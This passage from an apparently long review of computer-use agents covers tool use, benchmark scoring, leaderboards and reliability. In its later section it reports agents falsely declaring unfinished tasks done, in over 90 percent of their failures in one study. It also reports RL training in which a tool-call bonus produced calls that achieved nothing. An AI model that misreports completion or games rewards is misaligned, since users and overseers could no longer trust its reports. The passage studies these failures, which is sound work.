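Chen and colleagues emphasize the rise from 38.8 to 53.6 percent. Training with the screen alone accounts for 11.6 of those 14.8 points, and the shell added the other 3.2. The shell also cut the number of steps by 37 percent, so its main benefit was speed, though the step counts may overstate this a little because one step can contain several clicks and a command. Removing the bonus for choosing well hardly changed accuracy, but RL then shortened attempts by 18 percent instead of 29.

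*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a much bigger benefit. Its trained agent completed a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks with a command line than without one. However, the agent had learned to rely on the command line, so taking it away can show a larger gap than comparing the agent with a model trained to use only the screen.

The trained HybridCUA model used commands for 86 percent of its content-editing steps and 98 percent of its checks on results, but it used the screen for 58 percent of the steps that adjusted position or layout.

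Fan and colleagues tried a simpler method, with less success. They trained the model with RL without first showing it how to use the tools, and gave it a bonus for each new tool call that ran and could change something. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which it used a tool rose from 3 to 33 percent, but accuracy on tasks outside the training set did not improve.

The tool calls nearly always ran, but many did nothing useful. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls that used text patterns or the 16 file conversions had the intended effect. The software reported success even when a search pattern matched no text. The model had learned to call tools but not what to put in the calls, and a bonus for calling tools could not teach it that.

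Models may need demonstrations to learn to use tools. Hu and colleagues had a language model invent tools that could replace stretches of recorded clicks, then checked each imagined call against the screenshot at the end of the stretch. This produced 10,000 trajectories that mixed clicks and tool calls, without anyone building the tools. After training on these and then on live tasks with real tools, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 percent with tools and 42.9 percent without them. When the team skipped the demonstrations, the model made almost no tool calls for most of its reinforcement learning.

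Code can also distort RL because a script has many more tokens than a click. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *OS-Helix* that their agent used more and more code in early runs while its performance fell. They attribute this to long code actions dominating the updates, so they changed the training to weight actions by step rather than by length.

Strong commercial models may need only good instructions to use code and accessibility data alongside the screen. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such models all three without further training. When they added a written guide to the interface, the share of screen and accessibility calls rejected as malformed fell from 17.4 to 1.4 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test with longer tasks, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2 percent of tasks with this interface, 3.8 percentage points more than its official result,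 at 20 percent lower cost. The two results come from different setups, so the interface may not explain the whole gain.

Mixing interfaces also creates a new kind of error. A command might open a window over a button, leaving the agent with coordinates from an outdated screenshot. The system built by Wang and colleagues compares the current window layout with the one in the last screenshot before each click. If they differ, it blocks the click and sends the model a new screenshot.

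### Making screenshots and steps cheaper

Giving an agent tools doesn't automatically reduce the number of tokens it processes. In the study by Fan and colleagues, each screenshot took about 2,000 tokens and the agent kept the last four. The reasoning model processed 313,000 input tokens per task with the screen alone and 337,000 with tools available, because it rarely used the tools but their descriptions still added to its input.

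The team then kept only two screenshots and replaced the one after each successful tool call with a short note. Input fell to 220,000 tokens, but accuracy fell from 34.5 to 30.6 percent. Nearly all the reduction in tokens came from keeping fewer screenshots. The note can also hide a failure. If a find-and-replace call reports success but changes nothing, the omitted screenshot would have been the best evidence of the problem.

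Retraining the model with the reduced input recovered the loss. The retrained model scored 37.8 percent at 53 percent of the input cost, while the original model with full input scored 33.0 percent in the same round of tests. Most of that gain came from tasks in the training set, and the two models did about equally well on the other 235 tasks. A third model, retrained with full input, scored 41.0 percent, so using fewer screenshots may still reduce accuracy somewhat when both models get extra training.

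Other methods keep the screenshots but compress them. Bai and colleagues describe ShowUI, which drops 33 percent of visual tokens as redundant, and SimpAgent, which compresses the images in its history into 64 tokens. ST-Lite instead keeps only 10 to 20 percent of the intermediate results that a model stores while reading its input. The model then writes its output 2.45 times as fast, but the whole process is only 1.40 times as fast because reading the input takes as long as before. These figures imply that writing originally took about half the total time.

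Quantization speeds up a model by storing its numbers less precisely. For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance used 4 bits for each parameter and 8 bits for the values the network computes as it runs. At 4 bits, 230 billion parameters take up 115 gigabytes, compared with 460 at the usual 16 bits. The quantized version generates 47 tokens per second instead of 29.6, and an average step takes 2.5 seconds instead of 4.0. A 50-step task would take about two minutes instead of more than three.

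The faster, quantized version scored 44.4 percent on OSWorld, down from 47.5. That is a loss of about 11 tasks, or roughly two thirds of what the final round of RL had added, though ByteDance considers the speedup worth the loss. In HybridCUA, the shell cut the number of steps by about the same proportion as quantization cut the time per step, and the score went up. Replacing clicks with commands is therefore the more attractive way to save time when a task allows it, but the agent must have learned to use them.

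### When the screen is the only way in

In the study by Fan and colleagues, tools could not help with 79 of the 309 tasks. GIMP, Thunderbird and Chrome had no MCP tools, and in other applications no available tool fitted the task. Agents also need the screen for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and for much of the work inside web pages.

A general shell can reach some programs that have no tools, but only through a command or file. Chen and colleagues note that some applications have no usable command line and some computers restrict shell access. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), an agent for scientific software can send written commands to the molecular viewer ChimeraX, but it operates the astronomy program Celestia only through the screen.

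Accessibility data does not fill every gap either. It has trouble with custom drawing areas, and Wang and colleagues point out that it may omit items in a long list until they appear on the screen.

Even a task that suits tools can require a click. In one example from Hu and colleagues, an agent had to add two folders to a workspace in the code editor VS Code. It added both with tool calls, but the editor then opened a window asking whether to trust the files' authors, and the agent had to click a button to finish.

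## Success rates on desktops, phones and websites

How an online benchmark checks the final result has a large effect on what its score means.

### How four benchmarks check their results

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu that involve web pages, desktop programs, files and work across several applications. According to XLANG Lab's official page for the benchmark, each task has a configuration file that sets up the machine beforehand and collects the relevant files afterwards. A script then checks the result. If the task is to merge two data files, the script checks only the merged file, not the steps the agent took to produce it.

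WindowsAgentArena uses the same approach on Windows. AndroidWorld tests agents in 20 apps on an emulated phone. It randomizes task details such as names and phone numbers, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of taps. Its scripts check the result in the phone's data, for example by looking for a new contact.

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. The benchmark's developers can't check results in a site's own database, such as an airline's, so a person or a model has to judge each attempt from its screenshots and actions.

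The table compares the success rates of people, as measured by each benchmark's developers, with those ByteDance reports for UI-TARS-2:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who or what checks the result | People (%) | UI-TARS-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, original version | 369 | Script | 72.4 | 47.5 |
| WindowsAgentArena | 154 | Script | 74.5 | 50.6 |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | Script | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | Person or model | – | 88.2 |

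Of the four tests, UI-TARS-2 scored highest on the only one that doesn't use scripts to check success. It had practised mostly in a browser, which may explain the high score, but a lenient judge could also have raised it.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, suggests that an older test called WebVoyager overstated what web agents could do. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had reported a success rate of about 89 percent on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, with people judging the attempts, the same agent completed 30 percent of tasks. The best agent in the study, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61 percent. Browser Use scored higher on WebVoyager partly because many of that test's tasks were easy. A simple agent that relied on Google Search could complete about half of them. WebVoyager's automatic grading also agreed poorly with human judgments.

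The verdicts of WebJudge, the study's automatic judge, match human judgments about 85 percent of the time. If a judge with that accuracy had given UI-TARS-2 its 88.2 percent score, the true rate could be as low as 73 percent, if every error were a false approval, or as high as 100 percent.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

The scripts that check whether an agent completed a task can also be wrong. By July 2025, companies and research groups had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes several kinds of these problems.

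Some tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed the data export that one task required, and other sites had started blocking automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for a purple background that didn't specify the shade.

Other tasks had more valid solutions than the scripts accepted. One instruction to join two data files left out what to do with the second file's header row, so the team changed the script to accept any sensible choice. The developers had also marked some tasks as impossible, such as changing the background in the code editor VS Code, but agents found a way to do them with an extension.

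Even the speed of the computer could affect the score. In one task, the setup program pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the right line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the agent could start with the cursor in the wrong place.

The team mostly repaired the scripts and didn't change the tasks, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. It also moved testing to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 machines can run at once. Developers usually get a verified score by having XLANG Lab run their agent, but a trusted institution can submit its own records instead.

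With 15 steps, UI-TARS-72B scored 22.7 percent on the original OSWorld and 24.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified. With 50 steps, it scored 24.6 and 25.8 percent. The repairs therefore seem to have raised this model's score by little more than one point. A stronger model could gain more, because it is more likely to find a valid solution that the old scripts rejected.

### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

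When OSWorld was released in April 2024, the best model completed 12.2 percent of its tasks. Aguvis-72B, working alone, completed 10.3 percent later that year, and UI-TARS-72B completed 24.6 percent in January 2025. All these scores are from the original version of OSWorld.

The next table is for OSWorld-Verified. It comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026. Every entry uses screenshots without accessibility data or an extra channel for running code:

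| Model | Type | Date of result | Step budget | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | Specialized | July 2025 | 100 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | July 2025 | 50 | 43.9 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Specialized | October 2025 | 100 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | Specialized | March 2026 | 50 | 55.4 |
| Holo3 | Specialized | April 2026 | 100 | 80.4 |
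| Claude Opus 5 | General | August 2026 | 100 | 83.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0 |

The best screenshot-only score nearly doubled in about a year, a much larger gain than the repairs could explain. It then barely changed up to October 2026, when the tracking site Steel.dev listed a hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 86.1 percent. The highest verified score of any kind is 90.2 percent, from Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can also run code.

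Claude Fable 5's score is higher than the 72.4 percent that people achieved, but those people took the original version of the test. Some of the faults that caused agents' valid answers to be marked wrong would have affected people too, so people would probably do better on the repaired version. XLANG Lab still used the old human figure after the repairs. It divided CoAct-1's 60.76 percent on OSWorld-Verified by about 72 and concluded that the system had reached 84.4 percent of human performance, which is probably somewhat too high. On short desktop tasks, the best agents now seem to be roughly as successful as the people in the original study, but a direct comparison would require new human results.

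### Specialized and general models

XLANG Lab calls a model general if operating computers is one of many things it can do, and specialized if its developers trained it specifically for that. It lists agentic frameworks separately.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab reported that specialized models scored 25 to 40 percent on OSWorld-Verified, general models 35 to 44 percent and frameworks 45 to 61 percent. Among models that use only the screen, UI-TARS-2 took the lead from Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook it later that month. Holo3, from the French company H Company, led from April 2026 until July, when Meta's general model Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7 percent. Holo3 is still within six points of Claude Fable 5. Its full name, Holo3-35B-A3B, indicates 35 billion parameters with about 3 billion active at a time, which is small for a model that scores this high.

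Holo3, a small specialized model, comes close to the top general models, but it is an exception. The next specialized model, GUI-Owl-1.5 32B, scored 25 points lower than Holo3, although with half the step budget. General models hold most of the top places, and several that anyone can download or use cheaply score above 70 percent.

The leaderboard also categorizes models inconsistently. It lists EvoCUA as a general model even though Meituan built it to operate computers, and it lists a July 2025 version of UI-TARS as general but UI-TARS-2 as specialized.

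### Which desktop tasks were hardest

In early tests on the original OSWorld, Aguvis-72B completed five of the 24 operating-system tasks, such as changing a setting (about 21 percent), but only about four of the 101 workflows that involved several applications (less than 4 percent). The workflow result is better evidence because it is based on more tasks.

The verified leaderboard gives only overall scores, but we can use them to calculate a minimum success rate on multi-application workflows for newer models. At 86 percent overall, Claude Fable 5 would fail about 52 of 369 tasks. Even if all 52 were among the 101 workflows, it would still have completed at least about 49 percent of the workflows, roughly twelve times Aguvis's rate. The same calculation for Holo3 gives at least 28 percent. If the testers left out eight tasks that need Google Drive, as the rules allow, both minimums could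 be a few points lower.

More detailed results from 2026 come from OSWorld 2.0, which sorts tasks by the difficulty they present instead of by application.

### OSWorld 2.0 and tasks that take hours

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original benchmark. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank records and fill in an old web portal. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. The agent also has to notice inconsistent evidence and ask the user about it.

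Trained annotators designed about 90 percent of the tasks from tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. The team built 31 websites of its own, including versions of email, banking and team chat, to avoid the problems that live websites had caused in the first OSWorld. A language model plays the user and can give only the information the developers have assigned to it. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible, and the team ran several strong agents on it to look for loopholes.

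Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which test the final state of the machine. The partial score is the share of available credit that an agent earns, while full completion requires passing every checkpoint. A language model judges things that a script can't, such as whether an email is appropriate, but these judgments make up only 11.5 percent of the total score.

The table compares the main results with scores on OSWorld-Verified. The GPT-5.5 score on the older test comes from OpenAI and appears in a comparison by R&D World (2026). The OSWorld 2.0 results use a budget of 500 steps:

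| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, full completion (%) | OSWorld 2.0, partial score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 18.2 | 48.9 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 4.6 | 22.1 | $6.60 |
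| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3 | 2.8 | 21.5 | $3.80 |

The last four models scored within about three points of each other on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned almost twice as much partial credit as the other three, despite having the lowest score of the four on the easier test. Qwen may have been at a disadvantage because it ran with its written reasoning turned off. Results on short tasks evidently don't predict how well a model will handle long ones.

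Partial scores are much higher than completion rates because one missed checkpoint is enough to fail a task. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 25 percent of tasks (0.95 to the power of 27). Someone taking over from an agent with a partial score of 55 percent would first have to find out which parts are wrong, so the score doesn't mean the agent can do 55 percent of the work and leave the rest to a person.

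Including failed attempts, each completed task costs about $351 with Claude Opus 4.8, $196 with GPT-5.5 and $185 with Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are the cost per task divided by the completion rate, and they don't include the time a person needs to check the results.

Agents complete a smaller share of tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10 percent of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer tasks. Even among tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44 percent were hard for the agents and only 11 percent were easy, judging by the average partial score.

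GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that require visual precision (51.2 against 43.9 percent) and on editing images, video and other media (47.0 against 44.0 percent). Claude Opus 4.7 earned more on tasks where the agent needs to ask the user for help (52.0 against 43.1 percent), but this difference is weak evidence because there are only six such tasks, compared with 45 that require visual precision.

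These results measure more than the ability to work through a screen. All the models received screenshots, but terminal commands made up about 25 percent of their actions, nearly as many as clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. The benchmark checks the final state, so an agent can earn credit for a correct result without clicking through the interface.

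### OSWorld 2.0 scores since June

Partial scores rose quickly over the summer. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated in September, combines official results with those that companies have reported:

| Model | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1 |
| Navigator n2 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 |
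| Kimi K3 | 58.3 |

The top entries aren't directly comparable. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra comes from an August version of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent, three points above its entry in the table, and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent, only 2.4 points below GPT-6 Astra.

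OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further improvements in computer use.

Full completion is still much lower. Wang and colleagues report an official completion rate of 31.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, or about 34 of 108 tasks, well above the 20.6 percent Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in June. Claude Opus 5 left the remaining tasks unfinished or got them wrong in some respect.

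Locating elements on the screen is becoming a smaller part of the problem. UI-TARS-72B scored 38.1 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, and OpenAI reports 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Neither UI-TARS-2 nor Holo3 appears on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard. Yutori supplied the score for its own agent, Navigator n2. The evidence that specialized models can keep up with general ones therefore comes mainly from short tasks.

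### Windows, macOS, phones and professional software

Strong results on Ubuntu don't guarantee similar results on other systems. In the experiment by Sumyk and Kosovan, UI-TARS did far worse on macOSWorld than on WindowsAgentArena or OSWorld. Even after separate training for each system, its macOS score was less than half its score on either of the other two. The three tests contain different tasks, so the macOS tasks may be harder. The model may also have seen too little of macOS, since public collections of desktop recordings are small.

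On phones, the UI-TARS family's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 46.6 to 73.3 percent during 2025. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), specialized agents are close to the benchmark's limit on simple tasks within one app. A high score can reflect training in the apps being tested. When Liu and colleagues trained two agents in AndroidWorld's apps, their scores rose three to four times as much on AndroidWorld as on MobileWorld, which uses other apps.

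*Agents' Last Exam* covers professional software with more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields. The agents use real programs on Windows and Linux, and scripts or model judges compare the files they produce with hidden reference files. OpenAI reports 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7 for Claude Fable 5. But agents can also use code and web access, and according to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34 percent of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool. The scores are therefore good evidence of professional ability in general, but weaker evidence of how well agents work from the screen.

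### How the step budget changes the ranking

A larger step budget gives an agent more time to finish, but some models benefit far more than others. Yutori lists these success rates on OSWorld-Verified, in percent:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
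| OpenAI o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |

With 15 steps, OpenCUA-72B was about eight points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, but with 50 steps they were only one point apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led OpenCUA-72B by four points with 15 steps and by 18 with 100. Extra steps help an agent only if it can use them to make progress or correct a mistake. UI-TARS-72B gained just three points from having almost seven times as many steps.

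Step counts also aren't always comparable, because some agents on OSWorld 2.0 can send several actions in one step. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps when it was limited to one action at a time. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5, which always groups its actions, got a partial score of 46.7 percent, against 20.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 without grouping. With 500 steps, the two models were almost level, at 49.5 and 49.1 percent, so much of GPT-5.5's advantage at 150 steps probably came from how the test counted steps.

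### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on the harness, the program that sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first scored 79.6 percent on OSWorld-Verified. After Anthropic revised its harness, the same model scored 85.4 percent, according to R&D World, and Steel.dev notes that the new result replaced the old one. The increase of almost six points is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Holo3. Other settings may have changed too, so the harness may not account for the whole increase.

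Four frameworks on the verified leaderboard use Claude Opus 4.5 and make one attempt of up to 100 steps at each task. Their scores range from 66.0 to 76.3 percent. Running code can also raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent using only the screen and 81.5 percent in the Pointer Agent framework, which can also run code, although the framework may help in other ways.

Some systems attempt a task several times and choose the best one. Agent S3, a framework built on GPT-5, scored 62.6 percent with one attempt and 69.9 percent when it chose from ten. The leaderboard labels such results, which matters because a user would have to pay for all ten attempts. Choosing is also harder outside a test, where the first attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

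### Small differences and single runs

Most published scores come from one run. Among the screenshot-only entries from 2026 on the verified leaderboard, only Holo3 has two runs, which differed by roughly three to four points. That difference is larger than the 2.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, so the leaderboard can't establish which of those two is better. The leaderboard also lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for models with a single run, but one run can't show how much a model's scores vary.

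Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 43.9 to 41.4 percent when its step limit rose from 50 to 100. The higher limit is unlikely to have hurt its performance, so the drop probably reflects variation between runs.

The choice of tasks can also change a score. XLANG Lab lets developers leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, which often fail to load. An agent that completed 310 of the other 361 tasks would score 85.9 percent, or 84.0 percent if it also attempted those eight and failed them all.

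### Unfinished attempts and changed judges

OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks. When Qin and colleagues tested UI-TARS, they treated an unfinished attempt as declaring the task impossible. Under that rule, an agent that did nothing useful until it ran out of steps would pass all 30 and score 8.1 percent.

The rule affects weak agents' scores most, because they run out of steps more often and complete fewer tasks in other ways. Under the stricter scoring by Lu and colleagues, UI-TARS-7B-DPO lost about 16 tasks, a number equal to more than half of the impossible tasks. For an agent that scores 86 percent, the rule could affect only a small part of the result. Early scores such as those of UI-TARS may therefore overstate what the agents could do by several points, and the real improvement since then may be slightly larger than the increase in published scores.

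OSWorld 2.0 scores can depend on which models act as the judge and the simulated user. The official runs use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long tasks, instead used the same Qwen model to do the work, judge the parts that scripts can't check and answer the agent's questions. A model may score its own work too highly, but model verdicts make up only 11.5 percent of the total score, so a lenient judge could add at most 11.5 points. A simulated user that gives more helpful answers could also raise scores on the few tasks that require asking for information. The system also had command-line tools, so its results aren't comparable with those of agents that use only the screen.

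## How tasks fail and how often a success repeats

A success rate of 80 percent can describe two different agents. An inconsistent agent has an 80 percent chance of success each time it tries any task. Retrying a failed task often works, but the agent completes the same task three times in a row only 51 percent of the time (0.8³), so its user has to check every result. A consistent agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Retrying never helps, but its user can learn which tasks to give it.

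Two measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k attempts. Pass^k measures reliability, as the share of tasks the agent completes in all k attempts. Over three attempts, the inconsistent agent scores 99 percent on pass@3 and 51 percent on pass^3, while the consistent agent scores 80 percent on both.

Researchers can estimate pass^k from a larger number of attempts. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all succeeded:

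pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

With six successes in ten attempts, pass^3 is 20 / 120, or about 17 percent. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran the framework Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time, so its result varied between runs on about 42 percent of the tasks.

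They also ran six agents three times each. The last two columns are calculated from their results:

| Agent | Average success (%) | All three runs succeed (%) | All three, if every task were equally hard (%) | Chance that a success repeats in both other runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 34.6 | 87 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19.1 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13.1 | 70 |
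| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 67 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 60 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 55 |

All six agents repeated their successes far more often than they would have if every task were equally hard for them, so many of their successes come from tasks they complete nearly every time. But none is fully consistent. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed a task, it had a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of the other two attempts. In this group, agents that succeeded more often also repeated their successes more often.

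A stable average can hide changes in which tasks succeed. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice, using only the screen. It passed 52.5 percent both times, but about 48 tasks (17.3 percent) changed outcome, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), six set-ups each ran 361 desktop tasks three times. Depending on the set-up, between 11.8 and 20.4 percent of the tasks (about 43 to 74) had both a run that failed and a run that at least partly succeeded.

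Agents also struggle to repeat their successes in specialized software. *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026) reports that pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, fell rapidly as k increased for every agent tested, including those that worked through code. The agents that used the graphical interface completed less than 40 percent of the full tasks even when repeated success was not required.

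Some tasks fail every time. In *PreAct* (2026), three AndroidWorld tasks and one OSWorld task failed in all five repeats, with both Claude and Gemini and under every setting. One of these tasks was to set a phone's brightness to maximum. *PreAct* attributes the failures to the way the agent's software read and operated those interfaces, such as by scrolling on a slider that didn't respond to scrolling. More attempts or a better model would not help with these tasks.

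### Why the same task can end differently

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which could explain why an agent doesn't always repeat a success. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness by making three of the models give the same output for the same input. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average rose from 25.3 to 29.0 percent, and its pass^3 rose from 15.2 to 20.5 percent. OpenCUA also improved, but Qwen3-VL-8B got worse.

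Even without this randomness, 29 percent of UI-TARS's successes did not repeat in both other runs. The remaining differences must come from the model's input. *GUI-HARVEST* shows two clean restarts, one minute apart, whose first screenshots already differed. A slow page or an unrelated dialog can change the agent's next click, which changes the next screen, and the two attempts become increasingly different.

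Small visual differences unrelated to the task can make an agent less reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the test computers, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which could be chance, and Kimi's score hardly changed.

The agent's choice of plan is another source of variation. Giving each agent a plan it had written in advance did not reliably help. Plans based on earlier attempts worked better for GPT-5, whose pass^3 rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent after two rounds, but Claude ended up slightly worse. The researchers told the planning model which earlier attempts had succeeded, which a user's agent would not normally know.

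### How errors add up and what recovery changes

Even rare errors add up over a long task. If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent that gets 98 percent of steps right has a 0.98ⁿ chance of completing n steps, or 74 percent for 15 steps and 36 percent for 50. To complete 80 percent of 50-step tasks, it would need to get 99.6 percent of steps right.

Recovery changes this a great deal. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, only the rest are fatal, and its chance becomes (1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))ⁿ:

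| Share of errors repaired | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 36% |
| Half | 86% | 61% |
| Four fifths | 94% | 82% |

GUI agents often recover from their mistakes. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built GraceBench, which maps the screens of ten phone apps and the actions that connect them. They compared 3,718 attempts by 11 models with these maps. Of the 1,294 successful attempts, 51 percent contained at least one wrong turn or loop.

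Good recovery can't make up for very frequent errors. UI-TARS-1.5-7B got back on course after about 80 percent of its detours, usually within about two steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so after only 56 to 58 percent. But UI-TARS went off course on about half of its steps and completed 10 to 15 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went off course on 12 to 19 percent of its steps and completed 64 percent of the tasks. The few errors a strong agent makes may be the hardest to repair. Recovery also uses up steps, and these agents had only 15.

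The table also assumes that the agent notices an error soon enough. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed in *BEAP-Agent* that an agent often notices an error several steps after making it. Their system, which uses GPT-4o to plan and UI-TARS-1.5-7B to act, can return to an earlier screen and try another route. It tried to go back on 35.8 percent of OSWorld tasks, and 65.5 percent of those attempts worked. The success rate rose only from 26.3 to 28.2 percent, a gain of about seven tasks. Evidently, an agent that gets back to a good screen may still not find the right route from there, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

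### Declaring success when the task is unfinished

If an agent wrongly declares a task finished, it makes no attempt to recover. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, using VLAA-GUI, a framework that adds checks around a general model. Without the framework's completion check, 95.5 percent of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld ended in a false claim of success, as did 91.9 percent with Gemini 3 Flash.

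The completion check has two parts. At the start, the agent turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen. When it judges that all of them are met, a separate call to the same model reviews the original instruction, the screen and the recent steps. The agent can stop only if both checks pass.

In one example, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. It changed one slide template and declared the task done. The reviewer rejected this because the number was still gray. The agent then looked up instructions online, found another template and changed that too, but the reviewer rejected the result again because the file was unsaved. The agent saved it, and the reviewer accepted.

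The check does much less for the overall numbers:

| Model, 100 steps | False claims without the check | False claims with it | Share of failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 105 | 91 | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 102 | 100 | 86.2% |

With the check on, the Claude agent completed about 262 of the 361 tasks and failed about 99, so at least a quarter of its claims to have finished were false. The reviewer is the same model as the agent and may make the same mistakes. It also works only from screenshots, so a verifier that can open files, like the one Cui and colleagues built, should catch more of these errors.

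The check raised Claude's success rate from 68.8 to 71.7 percent. On WindowsAgentArena with a 50-step budget, it raised Gemini's from 51.3 to 60.4 percent, but on OSWorld with the same budget, it lowered Gemini's rate from 66.0 to 63.1 percent. The drop may be due to the extra steps the check requires, which use up much of a limited budget. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, adding only the check increased the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3.

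### Repeating an action that does nothing

Estimates of how often agents get stuck in loops vary widely. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,265 attempts in which 72.3 percent of failures were timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions. In GraceBench, about 65 percent of failed attempts contained a loop, compared with 21 to 27 percent of successful ones. Before adding a remedy, Han and colleagues found loops in 12.1 percent of Claude's failures and 20.7 percent of Gemini's.

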